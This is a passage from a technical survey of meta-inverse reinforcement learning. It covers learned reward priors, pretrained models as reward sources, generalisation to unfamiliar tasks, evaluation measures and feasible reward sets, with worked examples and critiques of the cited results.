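Across the nine tasks, the number of target demonstrations ranged from 2 for the maze to 25 for block stacking, depending on difficulty. With only 5 demonstrations of the button task, MPG succeeded about 80% of the time. On the door-locking task, success kept rising as the number of demonstrations increased from 5 to 25.

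Liu and Zhang also tested the method with parts removed. The classifier and the proximity function each helped alone, and using both worked best. In most environments, MPG without the related tasks' demonstrations did about as well as MPG with only the proximity function, so the classifier's contribution comes mainly from the related tasks. In block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four improved the result, but increasing it to eight did not help further. For the lever, adding related tasks made almost no difference.

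Adding the proximity function to GAIL, without any related tasks, improved results on three of five tasks. But on the object-handling tasks this took 200 demonstrations of the target task, so the proximity function alone doesn't solve the shortage of demonstrations.

MPG saves work only if recordings of related tasks already exist. For each object-handling task, the learner had 2,000 demonstrations from hand-written control programs, 200 for each of ten related tasks. When Liu and Zhang provided 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG averaged 85% over five tasks, and simpler methods such as cloning and GAIL averaged 70%. Someone who had to record everything by hand for one new skill would therefore do better to record that skill 200 times.

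MPG also requires the recordings to be grouped by task, a requirement that PEMIRL had dropped. MPG's classifier needs these groups to form its training pairs. The recordings must also come from the same robot in the same kind of environment.

### Populations of interacting agents

The methods in the table assume a single agent whose environment doesn't respond to other agents' choices. When many agents interact, as taxi drivers do, modelling every pair quickly becomes impractical. A mean field game simplifies the problem by having each agent respond only to the population's distribution over states, called the mean field $\mu$.

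The policy and the mean field have to fit each other. The policy $\pi$ must be the best response to $\mu$, with the usual bonus for unpredictability, and $\mu$ must be what results when everyone follows $\pi$:

$$\mu^{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s}\mu^t(s)\sum_a \pi^t(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,\mu^t).$$

A pair that satisfies both conditions is an equilibrium. Earlier IRL methods for mean field games assumed that all agents share one reward, but Chen and colleagues write the reward as $r(s,a,\mu,m)$, where $m$ is a context variable like PEMIRL's. As in PEMIRL, the learner starts with unlabelled trajectories, but its encoder and reward must produce the right equilibrium for a new trajectory.

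One simulated game shows why the population matters for inferring a reward. In each step, an agent can go out or keep its distance. An agent that keeps its distance loses $m$ points and avoids infection. An agent that goes out loses no points for doing so, but if it is healthy, it catches the virus with probability 0.81 times the infected share of the population. An infected agent loses 1 point per step and recovers with probability 0.3.

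The learner needs to know the infected share of the population to interpret an agent's behaviour. The context $m$ is either 0.5 or 1. If it is 1, keeping a distance is as bad as being ill, so a rational agent always goes out. If it is 0.5 and the infected share stays constant, keeping a distance is worthwhile once more than about 37% of the population is infected. An agent who goes out while 10% are infected could have either reward. The same choice at 60% would point to $m = 1$, but would not prove it, because the experts' choices are partly random.

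Chen and colleagues call their encoder-weighted estimate of each context's mean field unbiased, but their formula doesn't divide by the total weight, so with two equally likely contexts, each estimated density would sum to 1/2 instead of 1.

The method was tested on the virus game, a malware game and a game in which firms invest in product quality. The policies it learned stayed close to the experts', and its results varied 32% less on average than those of two earlier methods. But the earlier methods assume a single reward, so they couldn't represent the two contexts in each game. The new trajectories came from the same two contexts as the training data, so the tests show that the method can recognise a known reward, but not whether it can infer a new one.

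The test procedure, as printed, trains the policy on the true reward with the inferred context. If Chen and colleagues ran it that way, the test would check only the encoder. But they write in their description of the metrics that they evaluated the learned reward, so this may be another printing error.

The taxi application fits the model less well than the simulated games do. Each value of $m$ defines a separate game with its own mean field, so drivers respond only to the density of drivers with the same preferences, whereas real taxis compete with every other taxi in the area. The model would suit several cities, each with its own kind of driver, better than one city with a mixture. In Queens, average profit per driver rose by 2.3% to 3.4%, or 11 to 16 cents a ride, depending on the price ceiling.

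### Pretrained models as the source of the prior

Large models trained on text and images already contain a lot of knowledge about what people want, so they might replace the training tasks altogether. Liu and Zhang hope such models will reduce MPG's need for sorted recordings.

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLORA, which learns a reward as a short computer program from five video demonstrations of one task, without using related tasks. A vision model or a person first marks the important objects in a reference image, such as the gripper and the handle it has to reach. Another pretrained model finds those objects in each new episode, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. The program uses the positions of these points relative to the objects, so changing the camera angle or background has little effect on the reward.

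A language model writes the program, which calculates the robot's progress from the tracked points. A numerical search tunes the program's constants, such as the distance that counts as touching, to fit the five demonstrations. The language model then revises the program based on the result, and the cycle repeats without the robot practicing.

FLORA adds the change in progress to the robot's reward as potential-based shaping, on top of a signal that is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In theory, a bad program can therefore slow down learning but can't change which policy is best. The problem is easier than in the rest of meta-IRL, because the success signal already defines the goal and the demonstrations only have to show what progress looks like. At the fork, this would be like already knowing that the expert wants the goal and not the dirt.

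Pure shaping has a weakness on long tasks because its terms cancel along the way. A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment earns almost the same shaping reward as one that never touched it. Xu, Sun and colleagues add milestones that preserve credit for partial progress and state that the guarantee about the best policy still holds.

The FLORA experiments covered eight tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and three tasks with a real arm: inserting a peg, opening a box and unscrewing a bulb. FLORA reportedly tracked progress and ranked attempts better than vision-language reward models. The same program also worked without retraining when the object, its position or the camera angle changed. This is transfer between versions of one task, whereas meta-IRL aims to transfer between tasks with different rewards.

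Pretraining also requires data, though someone else may have collected it. According to Xu, Sun and colleagues, SARM, a reward model trained on robot recordings, needed more than 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks like folding T-shirts. Another reward model, ReWiND, needed demonstrations of 20 tasks in the target environment. General-purpose vision-language models avoid this extra data collection, but their scores can jump from one moment to the next, which makes them unreliable as step-by-step rewards.

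*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) introduces Demo2Reward, which corrects such a model without changing its parameters. It uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to improve the written instruction that describes the task. The main aim is to reduce false positives, where the model predicts success too early and the robot learns to produce whatever caused the error. The pretrained model corresponds to PEMIRL's shared reward function and the instruction to its context variable, although a person can read the instruction. The paper reports better results than other vision-language reward models in simulation, and successful learning on a real robot.

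*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to resolve ambiguity like that at the fork. The learner receives demonstrations with spoken or written instructions, and the language model marks which parts of the state matter for each. Training then penalises a reward that changes when the irrelevant parts change. When an instruction is vague, the language model uses the demonstration to interpret it.

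In the fork example, such a mask identifies the relevant feature but not how much the expert cares about it, so the learner still needs demonstrations for that. Suppose the language model marks dirt as irrelevant, and the learner applies the earlier penalty with $\lambda = 1$, centred on zero. One trip to the left then gives the goal a weight of 0.40 and dirt none. After the layout changes, the agent heads for the goal 60% of the time, compared with 50% without the mask. Ten trips would raise this to 84% with the mask and leave it at 50% without. A prior learned from other tasks, with a mean weight of 4 for the goal, gave 98% after one trip.

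In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the whole reward as code and improves it over many generations, keeping the programs that best separate expert demonstrations from negative ones and reusing pieces of earlier programs. The paper tests the method on tasks in an Android phone's clock app and on BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written goals. In BabyAI, the method evolved rewards for single tasks and also one general reward that takes the written goal as input, which is close to what PEMIRL learns. The programs sometimes gave too little guidance for a policy to learn from, and asking the language model to add shaping terms helped.

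*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) also drops the demonstrations. Its method, PLARE, uses a vision-language model to compare images of the agent's behaviour against a written task description, then trains a policy directly on the resulting preferences. PLARE did better than earlier methods that generate rewards with such models, but it produces no reward that could train a new policy after the dynamics change. Training one would require collecting new behaviour and using the model to compare it again.

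Pretrained models can plausibly replace training tasks when most people would describe the goal in the same way, as with an open drawer. Even for these goals, the tests may overstate the models' performance. Meta-World's code is public, including the control programs that generated Liu and Zhang's demonstrations, so a language model may have been trained on solutions to the tasks. FLORA and Demo2Reward are mainly compared with other vision-language reward models, so it is unclear how either would perform against a prior learned from related tasks.

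The case is weaker for unwritten preferences that vary between people. A language model can guess that taxi drivers like profitable trips, but not how much a particular group of drivers dislikes a long journey back from the airport. Recordings of those drivers contain that information. *Masked IRL* trains one reward model on demonstrations of several preferences and uses a language model only to decide what matters in each.

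## What happens when the new task is unlike the training tasks?

A prior learned from other tasks helps only if the new task resembles them, and a task can differ from them in its appearance, its dynamics or its reward. The home robot may enter a house full of furniture it has never seen. It may get new wheels, so that the same commands move it differently. Or its new owner may have poor eyesight and want it to stay close, when everyone in the training data wanted it to keep its distance. For this owner, the prior biases the learner's estimate of the reward. Xu and colleagues tested new appearances and Yu and colleagues tested new dynamics, but the main experiments include almost no rewards outside the range of the training tasks.

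### New appearances

In SpriteWorld, Xu and colleagues built a second set of test tasks from five sprites that did not appear in meta-training. MandRIL lost less reward than every other method on these tasks too, and the recurrent network again lost more than 60 points.

Five sprites form only ten sets of three, so the test tasks reused the same few pictures, all from the same video game as the training sprites. The penalties for obstacles, grass and dirt did not change, nor did the rest of the task. Features that distinguish the training sprites, such as colour and outline, can also distinguish new ones. The result shows that MandRIL can recognise a familiar kind of goal when the sprites are new.

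The second test uses the simulated houses. The table gives success rates after five demonstrations for 173 tasks in houses the learner had never entered.

| Method | Pick-and-place | Navigation | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL before adapting | 4.3% | 34.6% | 25.3% |
| Average-gradient pre-training | 38.3% | 89.7% | 73.3% |
| From scratch | 48.1% | 89.9% | 76.5% |
| MandRIL | 56.3% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

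The starting reward is nearly useless for pick-and-place until the learner adapts it. After adaptation, MandRIL beats learning from scratch in unfamiliar houses by 8.2 points on pick-and-place and 1.1 on navigation. In familiar houses, it leads by 9.9 and 2.8 points.

As in the familiar houses, MandRIL's published total does not match its two success rates. The totals in the other three rows imply that 31% or 32% of the tasks are pick-and-place, but MandRIL's implies 24%. If the share were 32%, MandRIL's total would be about 80%, and its lead over learning from scratch would be about 3 points instead of 6.

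The main results also give a better estimate for the familiar houses than DAgger's results do. Every row except MandRIL's implies a share of 49% to 50%, so MandRIL's total there should be near 72%.

The lead in unseen houses also comes from very few tasks. About 55 of the 173 are pick-and-place, so the 8.2-point lead there is four or five tasks, and the navigation lead is about one. The houses were also not very unfamiliar, because the network's input marks 61 kinds of object and a new house is a new arrangement of the same kinds. The from-scratch learner had an advantage too, because its planning covers every view in the house, 2,258 on average. Those views include all the furniture, even though the learner has only five demonstrations of what to do with it.

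### New dynamics

After the barrier in the maze moved, a new policy trained on PEMIRL's inferred reward succeeded, so an inferred reward can still work when the dynamics change. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the learner must identify the true reward up to a constant to guarantee generalisation to new transition probabilities.

Maximum-entropy IRL can determine the reward from demonstrations under one set of dynamics only up to potential-based shaping at best, which allows rewards like "press east" in the corridor. More training tasks do not help if they all share the same dynamics, because a reward of this kind can explain the demonstrations in every one.

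The freedom may be even greater if the expert obeys safety constraints, such as a speed limit. The same work finds that the result about shaping depends on the entropy bonus in the expert's objective and may fail with other bonuses or with constraints.

### When a prior does more harm than good

The one-weight example shows how a reward outside the training range affects the learner. In this example, the weight has a variance of 0.25 across tasks, and each of the $n$ demonstrations gives a measurement of the weight with a noise variance of 1, so the prior counts as much as four demonstrations.

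Suppose that the new task's true weight lies at a distance $d$ from the mean. The prior then shifts the estimate by $4d/(4+n)$ on average, and the noise in the readings adds a variance of $n/(4+n)^2$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$\frac{16d^2+n}{(4+n)^2}.$$

Learning from scratch has an error of $1/n$. The prior gives the smaller error only when $d^2 < \tfrac12 + \tfrac1n$. For a between-task variance $\sigma^2$ and a noise variance $s^2$, the condition is

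$$d^2 < 2\sigma^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The limit on the squared distance is 1.5 after one demonstration and 0.75 after four. With more and more demonstrations, it falls towards 0.5.

| Demonstrations | From scratch | With the prior, distance 0.5 | With the prior, distance 1 | With the prior, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.146 |

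A distance of 0.5 is one standard deviation, which is typical of the training tasks. At a distance of 1, the prior still helps after one demonstration but hurts after four. At a distance of 2, it hurts throughout. After one demonstration, the error is 2.6 times that of learning from scratch, and after four it is more than 4 times. The ratio then falls because the readings gradually outweigh the prior mean.

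Even some tasks from the training distribution would have lower error without the prior. After one demonstration, the break-even distance is 1.22, or about 2.4 standard deviations, and 1.4% of tasks lie beyond it. After four demonstrations, 8% lie beyond the break-even distance. The prior still lowers the average error because it reduces the total error on the other tasks by more than it raises the total error on these.

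Training on more varied tasks gives a wider prior, which reduces error on unusual tasks but increases it on ordinary ones. If the learner assumes a prior variance of 1 instead of 0.25, the error after one demonstration falls from 2.6 to 1.25 for a task at a distance of 2 from the prior mean. On ordinary tasks, it rises from 0.2 to 0.31.

A real reward has many weights, and a prior can be right about most of them. For the owner with poor eyesight, the robot's prior is wrong about keeping its distance but right about not knocking over vases. Whether the prior helps overall depends on how much reward is at stake in each of these preferences.

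### What the benchmarks test

The standard experiments keep new tasks close to the training tasks by design. Xu and colleagues call it standard in meta-learning to assume that test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Yu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues make the same assumption in their problem statements.

| Experiment | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SMILe, half-cheetah | Speeds from 0 to 3, 0.1 apart | Speeds from 0.05 to 2.95, halfway between the training speeds |
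| SMILe, ant | 32 targets on a circle | 16 targets on the same circle, halfway between training targets |
| PEMIRL, ant | Forward and backward | The same two directions |
| PEMIRL, other domains | 100 tasks with different goals | 30 tasks with unseen goals |
| MandRIL, SpriteWorld | Fixed costs for obstacles, grass and dirt | The same costs, with familiar or new sprites |

In SMILe's half-cheetah experiment, a learner that ran at exactly the nearest training speed would have an error of 0.05. The smallest error that Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues report for SMILe is 0.102. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether SMILe works out new speeds or only recognises old ones. It also includes no speeds above 3, which would require the learner to go beyond the speeds it saw in training.

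Yu and colleagues do not report the range of PEMIRL's goal positions. They say the learner did not see the test goals in meta-training, but they define every new task as a draw from the same distribution $p(m)$ as the training tasks. The new goals therefore most likely lie among the 100 training goals, much as SMILe's new speeds lie among its training speeds.

In Gleave and Habryka's gridworld, when reward A was the new task, its neutral weight for gold was outside the range of the other tasks' weights, and two demonstrations were still enough. But the penalty was weak, since a $\lambda$ of 0.1 corresponds to an assumed variance of 10, which puts the break-even distance above 4 in the one-weight example. If a rewarded metal is worth 1 point, gold's weight was only 1 point from its average. The experiment shows that two demonstrations can correct a modest error in one weight when the prior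 is weak.

More recent work on learning from related tasks has not closed this gap. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports better transfer than earlier multi-task imitation methods, but it transfers a policy built from reusable skills. Liu and Zhang's method, MPG, avoids the problem by including the new task among its training tasks, so there is no separate meta-test. They contrast this with meta-learning, which aims to adapt quickly to a set of new tasks.

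### Can more demonstrations correct the prior?

If the new task's reward is outside the training range, more demonstrations should help, but whether they do depends on how the learner adapts. For example, SMILe's half-cheetah might train on speeds from 0 to 3 and then be given a new expert that runs at 5.

A learner like MandRIL compares the states the expert visits with those its current policy visits. The expert spends its time in states with a speed of 5 and the policy does not, so each gradient step raises the reward of those states, even though no training task rewarded them. In the one-parameter model of gradient descent, where each step removes 30% of the remaining distance, a learner that starts 2 units from the right value is 1.4 units away after one step, 0.34 after five and 0.002 after twenty.

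More demonstrations don't change these fractions, because MandRIL averages the visit counts instead of adding them up. Extra demonstrations do make the target of the gradient descent more accurate, so the learner can safely take more steps. But a learner that always stops after one step stays close to its starting reward, however many demonstrations it has.

PEMIRL's encoder stays fixed at meta-test and was never trained on a run at speed 5, so training does not determine its output for one. If it returns the context for speed 3, it will do the same for further demonstrations, and the agent will keep running at speed 3. Even if the encoder returned a sensible context for speed 5, the reward function would not have been trained on that context.

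Direct tests of this difference are scarce. The closest is the comparison on SpriteWorld, where the two networks that infer a reward in one pass also did much worse than MandRIL on unseen sprites, but that experiment changed the pictures and kept the kind of reward the same. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues found very little gain from giving SMILe's encoder more demonstrations of a half-cheetah's speed. One demonstration may simply be enough to show the speed, since all the test speeds were within the training range.

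The two approaches would be easy to combine. The learner could start from the encoder's context and then adjust it, and if necessary the reward's parameters, by gradient descent on the new demonstrations. It would stay close to the encoder's estimate when there are few demonstrations, but could move outside the training range when there are many. PEMIRL does not include this adjustment.

### Evidence from meta-reinforcement learning

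Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) also trains on many tasks, but at meta-test the agent receives reward signals from the new task instead of demonstrations. Some meta-RL experiments test on tasks outside the training range. For example, *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) trains a policy on one distribution of tasks and tests it on an entirely different one.

The most informative results come from *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces MetaBFM. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to produce a policy for any reward without further training. In one experiment, MetaBFM trained on 10,000 versions of a simulated walker, with walking as the only reward, and then adapted to new rewards in versions it had not seen. In another, it trained on 45 Meta-World robot-arm tasks and matched ordinary meta-RL on them, but failed on all five held-out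 tasks.

The researchers then gave all 50 robot-arm environments a new reward for reaching a hidden target, with targets the robot had already visited while exploring. MetaBFM adapted to this reward. So it could handle an unfamiliar reward that required familiar behaviour, and its failures came on tasks that required new behaviour. The same distinction probably matters in meta-IRL, where running at speed 5 is new behaviour but preferring silver to gold isn't. A meta-IRL learner also has to infer the reward from a demonstration, which MetaBFM did not, so meta-IRL would likely do worse than these results suggest.

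### What theory guarantees

In *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zhu (2024) bound the error for a new task. They wrote that theirs was the first theoretical work on meta-IRL. In their setting, the expert maximises a reward while keeping an expected total cost, such as wear or risk, within a budget. The learner has to infer both the reward and the cost from a few demonstrations, and it learns a prior for each.

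The two priors take forms familiar from MandRIL and from the shared average. For task $i$, the adapted reward parameters $\varphi_i$ and cost parameters $\eta_i$ are

$$\varphi_i = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta), \qquad \eta_i = \arg\min_\eta\; G_i(\eta;\varphi_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\eta-\omega\rVert^2.$$

Here $L_i$ is the negative log-probability of the task's demonstrations and $G_i$ is the loss for fitting the cost function. One gradient step from a learned starting point $\theta$ adapts the reward to the task, while a penalty pulls the cost parameters towards a learned centre $\omega$. Meta-training adjusts $\theta$ and $\omega$ so that the adapted reward and cost parameters explain other demonstrations of the same task, which requires many such demonstrations.

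Liu and Zhu prove that their algorithm gets within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a point where the gradient is zero in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many iterations. They also bound the error on an arbitrary new task and show that this error can be sufficiently small if the new task is "close" to the training tasks. The proofs assume, among other things, that the reward and cost functions and their derivatives are bounded.

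Likewise, the error in the one-weight example grows with the squared distance $d^2$ from the training mean. In both cases, someone with a new task can't calculate the guarantee in advance. The tasks in Liu and Zhu's setting differ in their rewards, costs and budgets, so how close a new task is depends on what the learner is trying to infer.

Theory for meta-RL goes further by covering training and test tasks that come from mismatched distributions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds for this case, including for a gradient-based algorithm, and relates them to how far the agent falls short of the best policy on the new task. The proofs have to account for the fact that, unlike in supervised learning, the agent's behaviour determines which data it collects. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time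 Safety* (2026) proves that its agent stays safe on new tasks, but leaves changes in the task distribution to future work.

### Recognising an unfamiliar task

A learner that can't rule out unfamiliar tasks in advance may still be able to detect one when its demonstration is improbable under the prior. In the one-weight example, the average of $n$ readings under the prior is centered on the training mean with a variance of $0.25 + 1/n$. A simple test flags the task if the average lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from that mean, which happens for 5% of tasks from the training distribution. The learner drops the prior for flagged tasks. The table shows the results for a task at a distance of 2.

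| Demonstrations | Chance of a flag | Error, always using the prior | Error, dropping the prior when flagged | Error from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 89% | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 0.146 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With one demonstration, the test misses more than half of these tasks and barely lowers the error. It becomes reliable after several demonstrations, but by then the prior helps less. Asking for a few more demonstrations when a task looks doubtful would therefore be better than deciding immediately.

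MandRIL, PEMIRL and SMILe have no such test built in, but adding one to MandRIL would be simple. Given two or more demonstrations, the learner can hold one back, adapt to the rest and calculate how probable the adapted reward makes the held-back demonstration. This calculation gives the loss that MandRIL minimises in meta-training, so running it on tasks kept out of meta-training shows what values to expect. The probability under the starting reward would not work as a test, because that reward isn't meant to fit any task, and neither would the probability after adapting to the same demonstration.

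For PEMIRL, the context alone could be misleading. If the encoder returns the context for speed 3 when the expert ran at 5, the context looks ordinary. A better check is to give this context to the meta-trained policy and calculate the probability it assigns to the expert's actions, which would probably be very low for a policy that runs at 3. This check assumes unchanged dynamics and requires a threshold for what probability is too low.

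A clumsy expert can also produce an improbable demonstration of a familiar task. Several demonstrations help separate the two explanations. The reward is probably unfamiliar if they are consistent with one another but not with the prior, and the expert is probably erratic if they are scattered.

Some unfamiliar rewards produce no warning. Suppose the prior at the fork assigns reward only to the goal, and a new expert values only dirt, by the same amount. This expert goes left exactly as often as the prior predicts, so no test based on probability can flag the demonstration. The learner concludes that the expert wants the goal, and the mistake shows only when the layout changes.

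## How would we know that the inferred reward is the right one?

In a simulator, researchers know the true reward and could compare it with the inferred one directly. They usually don't, because two rewards can differ in shaping or scale and still lead to the same best behaviour. Instead, they check how well the inferred reward predicts or produces behaviour, but a wrong reward can pass any one of these checks.

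### What each measure can miss

The fork, where a dirt path led to the goal and a grass path to an empty field, shows how the measures differ. Suppose the expert's true weights are 4 for the goal and 0 for dirt. The table shows scores for three inferred rewards in three layouts. The first layout is the original. In the second, grass leads to the goal and dirt to the empty field. The third is like the second but has three stretches of dirt on the way to the field. The loss is the expected value difference, which is the true reward lost by acting optimally on the inferred one.

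| Goal weight | Dirt weight | Probability of the expert's route, first layout | Loss, first layout | Loss, second layout | Loss, third layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 98% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 0 | 4 | 4 |

**The likelihood of held-out demonstrations** is the probability, under the inferred reward, of demonstrations that the learner didn't use for fitting. It reveals overfitting to one trajectory, but it can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour in the layouts where the held-out demonstrations took place. If these demonstrations come from the second layout, the likelihood is more sensitive than the loss. The middle reward has zero loss, but it gives the expert's route there a probability of 73% instead of 98%. This extra sensitivity depends on an accurate model of how often experts err.

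A reward passes the expected value difference test if its best policy is also the best policy for the true reward in the environment tested. The middle reward passes in two layouts and fails in the third, so zero loss in one rearranged layout doesn't guarantee zero loss in another.

Success rate, which Xu and colleagues used for the simulated houses, records whether the agent finished the task but not how. In SpriteWorld, a route that crosses an obstacle instead of grass loses 6 more points but still reaches the goal. A reward for reaching the goal and nothing else would therefore get a perfect success rate.

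The strictest test in common use is to train a new policy on the inferred reward in a changed environment and measure its return. In the maze, Yu and colleagues could distinguish PEMIRL from Meta-InfoGAIL only after they moved the barrier and trained new policies. But moving one barrier exposes only the reward errors that affect the route around it. A good reward can also fail the test, because a low return may come from the reinforcement learning. When Gleave and Habryka saw new policies fail on learned rewards, they could not tell from the returns alone how much of the failure was due to the reward.

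A few studies compare the inferred and true rewards directly, by their correlation over states. Correlation ignores scale, as it should, but it gives every state equal weight. Take a 100 by 100 grid where the terrain reward varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the goal cell adds 10 points. An inferred reward with the right terrain values but the goal in the wrong cell has a correlation of about 0.99 with the true reward, yet it sends the agent to the wrong place. Reward shaping can also lower the correlation without changing the best policy.

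Computing correlation, expected value difference or return requires the true reward, which nobody has when the demonstrator is a person. In that case we can measure only the likelihood of held-out demonstrations, and the success rate if someone can say what counts as success.

### What a learned prior can settle

Xu and colleagues note that people can infer the goals of others from one or a few demonstrations because they have built up strong priors about how other people do similar things. A learned prior is meant to do the same for a machine. Bayes' rule shows where its answer comes from. If two rewards $r$ and $r'$ give a demonstration $D$ the same probability, then

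$$\frac{p(r \mid D)}{p(r' \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid r)}{p(D \mid r')}\cdot\frac{p(r)}{p(r')} = \frac{p(r)}{p(r')}.$$

If two rewards explain the demonstration equally well, the demonstration does not change their relative odds under the prior. The prior can still favor one of them, but that preference is only as reliable as the evidence in the training tasks.

Sometimes the training tasks contain no such evidence. Suppose every recorded home has a rug under the dining table, and the home robot's experts steer around the diners. A reward for keeping away from people and a reward for keeping off rugs predict the same routes in every home. They therefore give every training demonstration the same probability, including the held-out ones, and meta-training scores them equally. Adding more homes like these would not change that. Which reward the learner ends up with depends on its starting parameters,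 the design of its network and any penalty on large weights, none of which is evidence about what the experts wanted.

The prior is defensible if the new home comes from the same distribution as the training homes, because the new home then also has a rug under the table and the robot behaves correctly with either reward. The ambiguity does no harm until the robot enters a home without rugs. But people want a reward instead of a copied policy mainly because they expect such changes, so the prior is hardest to defend in the cases where an inferred reward would be most useful.

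### When variation narrows the choice

Training tasks can vary enough to separate such rewards. At the fork, demonstrations in the first layout determine the sum of the goal and dirt weights, and those in the second determine the difference. If the expert takes the goal's route 98% of the time in both layouts, the sum and the difference are both about 4, so the goal has a weight of about 4 and dirt has a weight of 0.

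Changed dynamics can do the same for the shaping ambiguity. For a maximum causal entropy expert with policy $\pi$, rearranging the equation for the policy gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T}[V(s')].$$

Someone who watches the expert forever learns $\pi$ but not $V$. Any function $V$ gives a reward that fits, so there is one unknown number per state. Now let the same expert, with the same reward, act under different dynamics $T'$. This gives a second expression for $r$, with its own unknown function $V'$, and the two expressions have to agree for every state and action. The remaining freedom consists of pairs of functions $\phi$ and $\phi'$ that satisfy

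$$\phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T}[\phi(s')] = \phi'(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T'}[\phi'(s')] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Equal constants always satisfy this. If nothing else does, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant.

In the corridor with buttons for east and west, swapping the two buttons in every cell is enough to rule out "press east" as a reward, because the equations then have only constant solutions. If the buttons are swapped in just one cell, the equations allow any $\phi = \phi'$ that has the same value on both sides of that cell, so nearly all of the ambiguity remains. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires experts under "sufficiently different" dynamics, and this example shows why some difference between the dynamics is not enough.

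The argument requires the same reward in both environments, but meta-IRL tasks usually share dynamics and have different rewards. Each additional task adds a new unknown $V$ along with a new policy, so it does not narrow the shaping ambiguity.

Tasks that share part of their reward lie in between. Gleave and Habryka point to work on repeated IRL by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), where each task adds a component known to the learner to a common unknown one. According to Gleave and Habryka, a repeated IRL algorithm can even resolve the ambiguity of single-task IRL. The known components help to fix the scale. If a perfectly rational expert at the fork still goes left when the right route carries a known bonus of 3, but goes right for a bonus of 5, the left route is worth between 3 and 5. The known components don't show how that value divides between dirt and goal. They also can't remove shaping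 while the dynamics stay the same, because a potential added to the common component shifts the reward of every task without changing any policy. Removing shaping requires varying the environments or restricting the form of the reward.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Instead of choosing one reward, a learner can describe the whole set that the demonstrations allow. Researchers call this the feasible reward set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the idea to several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator $k$, the user declares a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward that demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The feasible set contains every reward that respects all the bounds:

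$$\mathcal{R} = \Big\{\, r \;:\; \max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k \,\Big\},$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Kim and colleagues scale all rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, since otherwise shrinking a reward would satisfy any bound.

Suppose a clumsy expert in the second layout of the fork heads for the goal seven times in ten. With true weights of 4 on the goal and 0 on dirt, this expert earns 2.8 instead of 4, a loss of 1.2. If the first layout has already fixed the sum of the weights at 4, declaring a bound of 1.2 on the loss rules out any reward that weights dirt more than 1.71 points above the goal. This excludes the reward with all its weight on dirt but not the even split. If the user overestimates the expert and declares a bound of 0.6, that bound excludes the true reward but still allows the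 even split.

Each new demonstrator adds constraints, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below $\alpha/|Z|$, where $|Z|$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside them. This is demanding, since with 400 visited pairs and a new demonstrator who spends a tenth of the time elsewhere, the bound has to be below 0.00025. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper also gives an exact one.

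Two further theorems bound the gap between this set of rewards and the one a perfect expert would give. One covers the case where some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal. The other needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator near their declared limit under a correct reward would exceed that limit under the wrong one. Neither theorem identifies the true reward, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies every bound and stays in the set.

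So the learner still needs a rule for choosing a reward. Kim and colleagues pick the one that maximises the gap in return between the average demonstrator and a poor baseline policy, which excludes the constant reward. In the fork's first layout, with a random walker as the baseline, this rule puts all the weight on dirt and goal together, but every split between the two scores equally well. A prior learned from other tasks could break that tie, and we could then tell from the size of the set how much of the answer came from the prior.

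The test used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In the harder version, each simulated demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. The table shows the mean loss of the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward. A loss of zero means that this policy is also optimal under the true reward.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

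Each shortcut is known to only one of the twenty demonstrators, and the other nineteen walk past it. Maximum-entropy IRL fits the pooled behaviour, so it infers that demonstrators prefer the longer route, when most of them don't know the shortcut exists.

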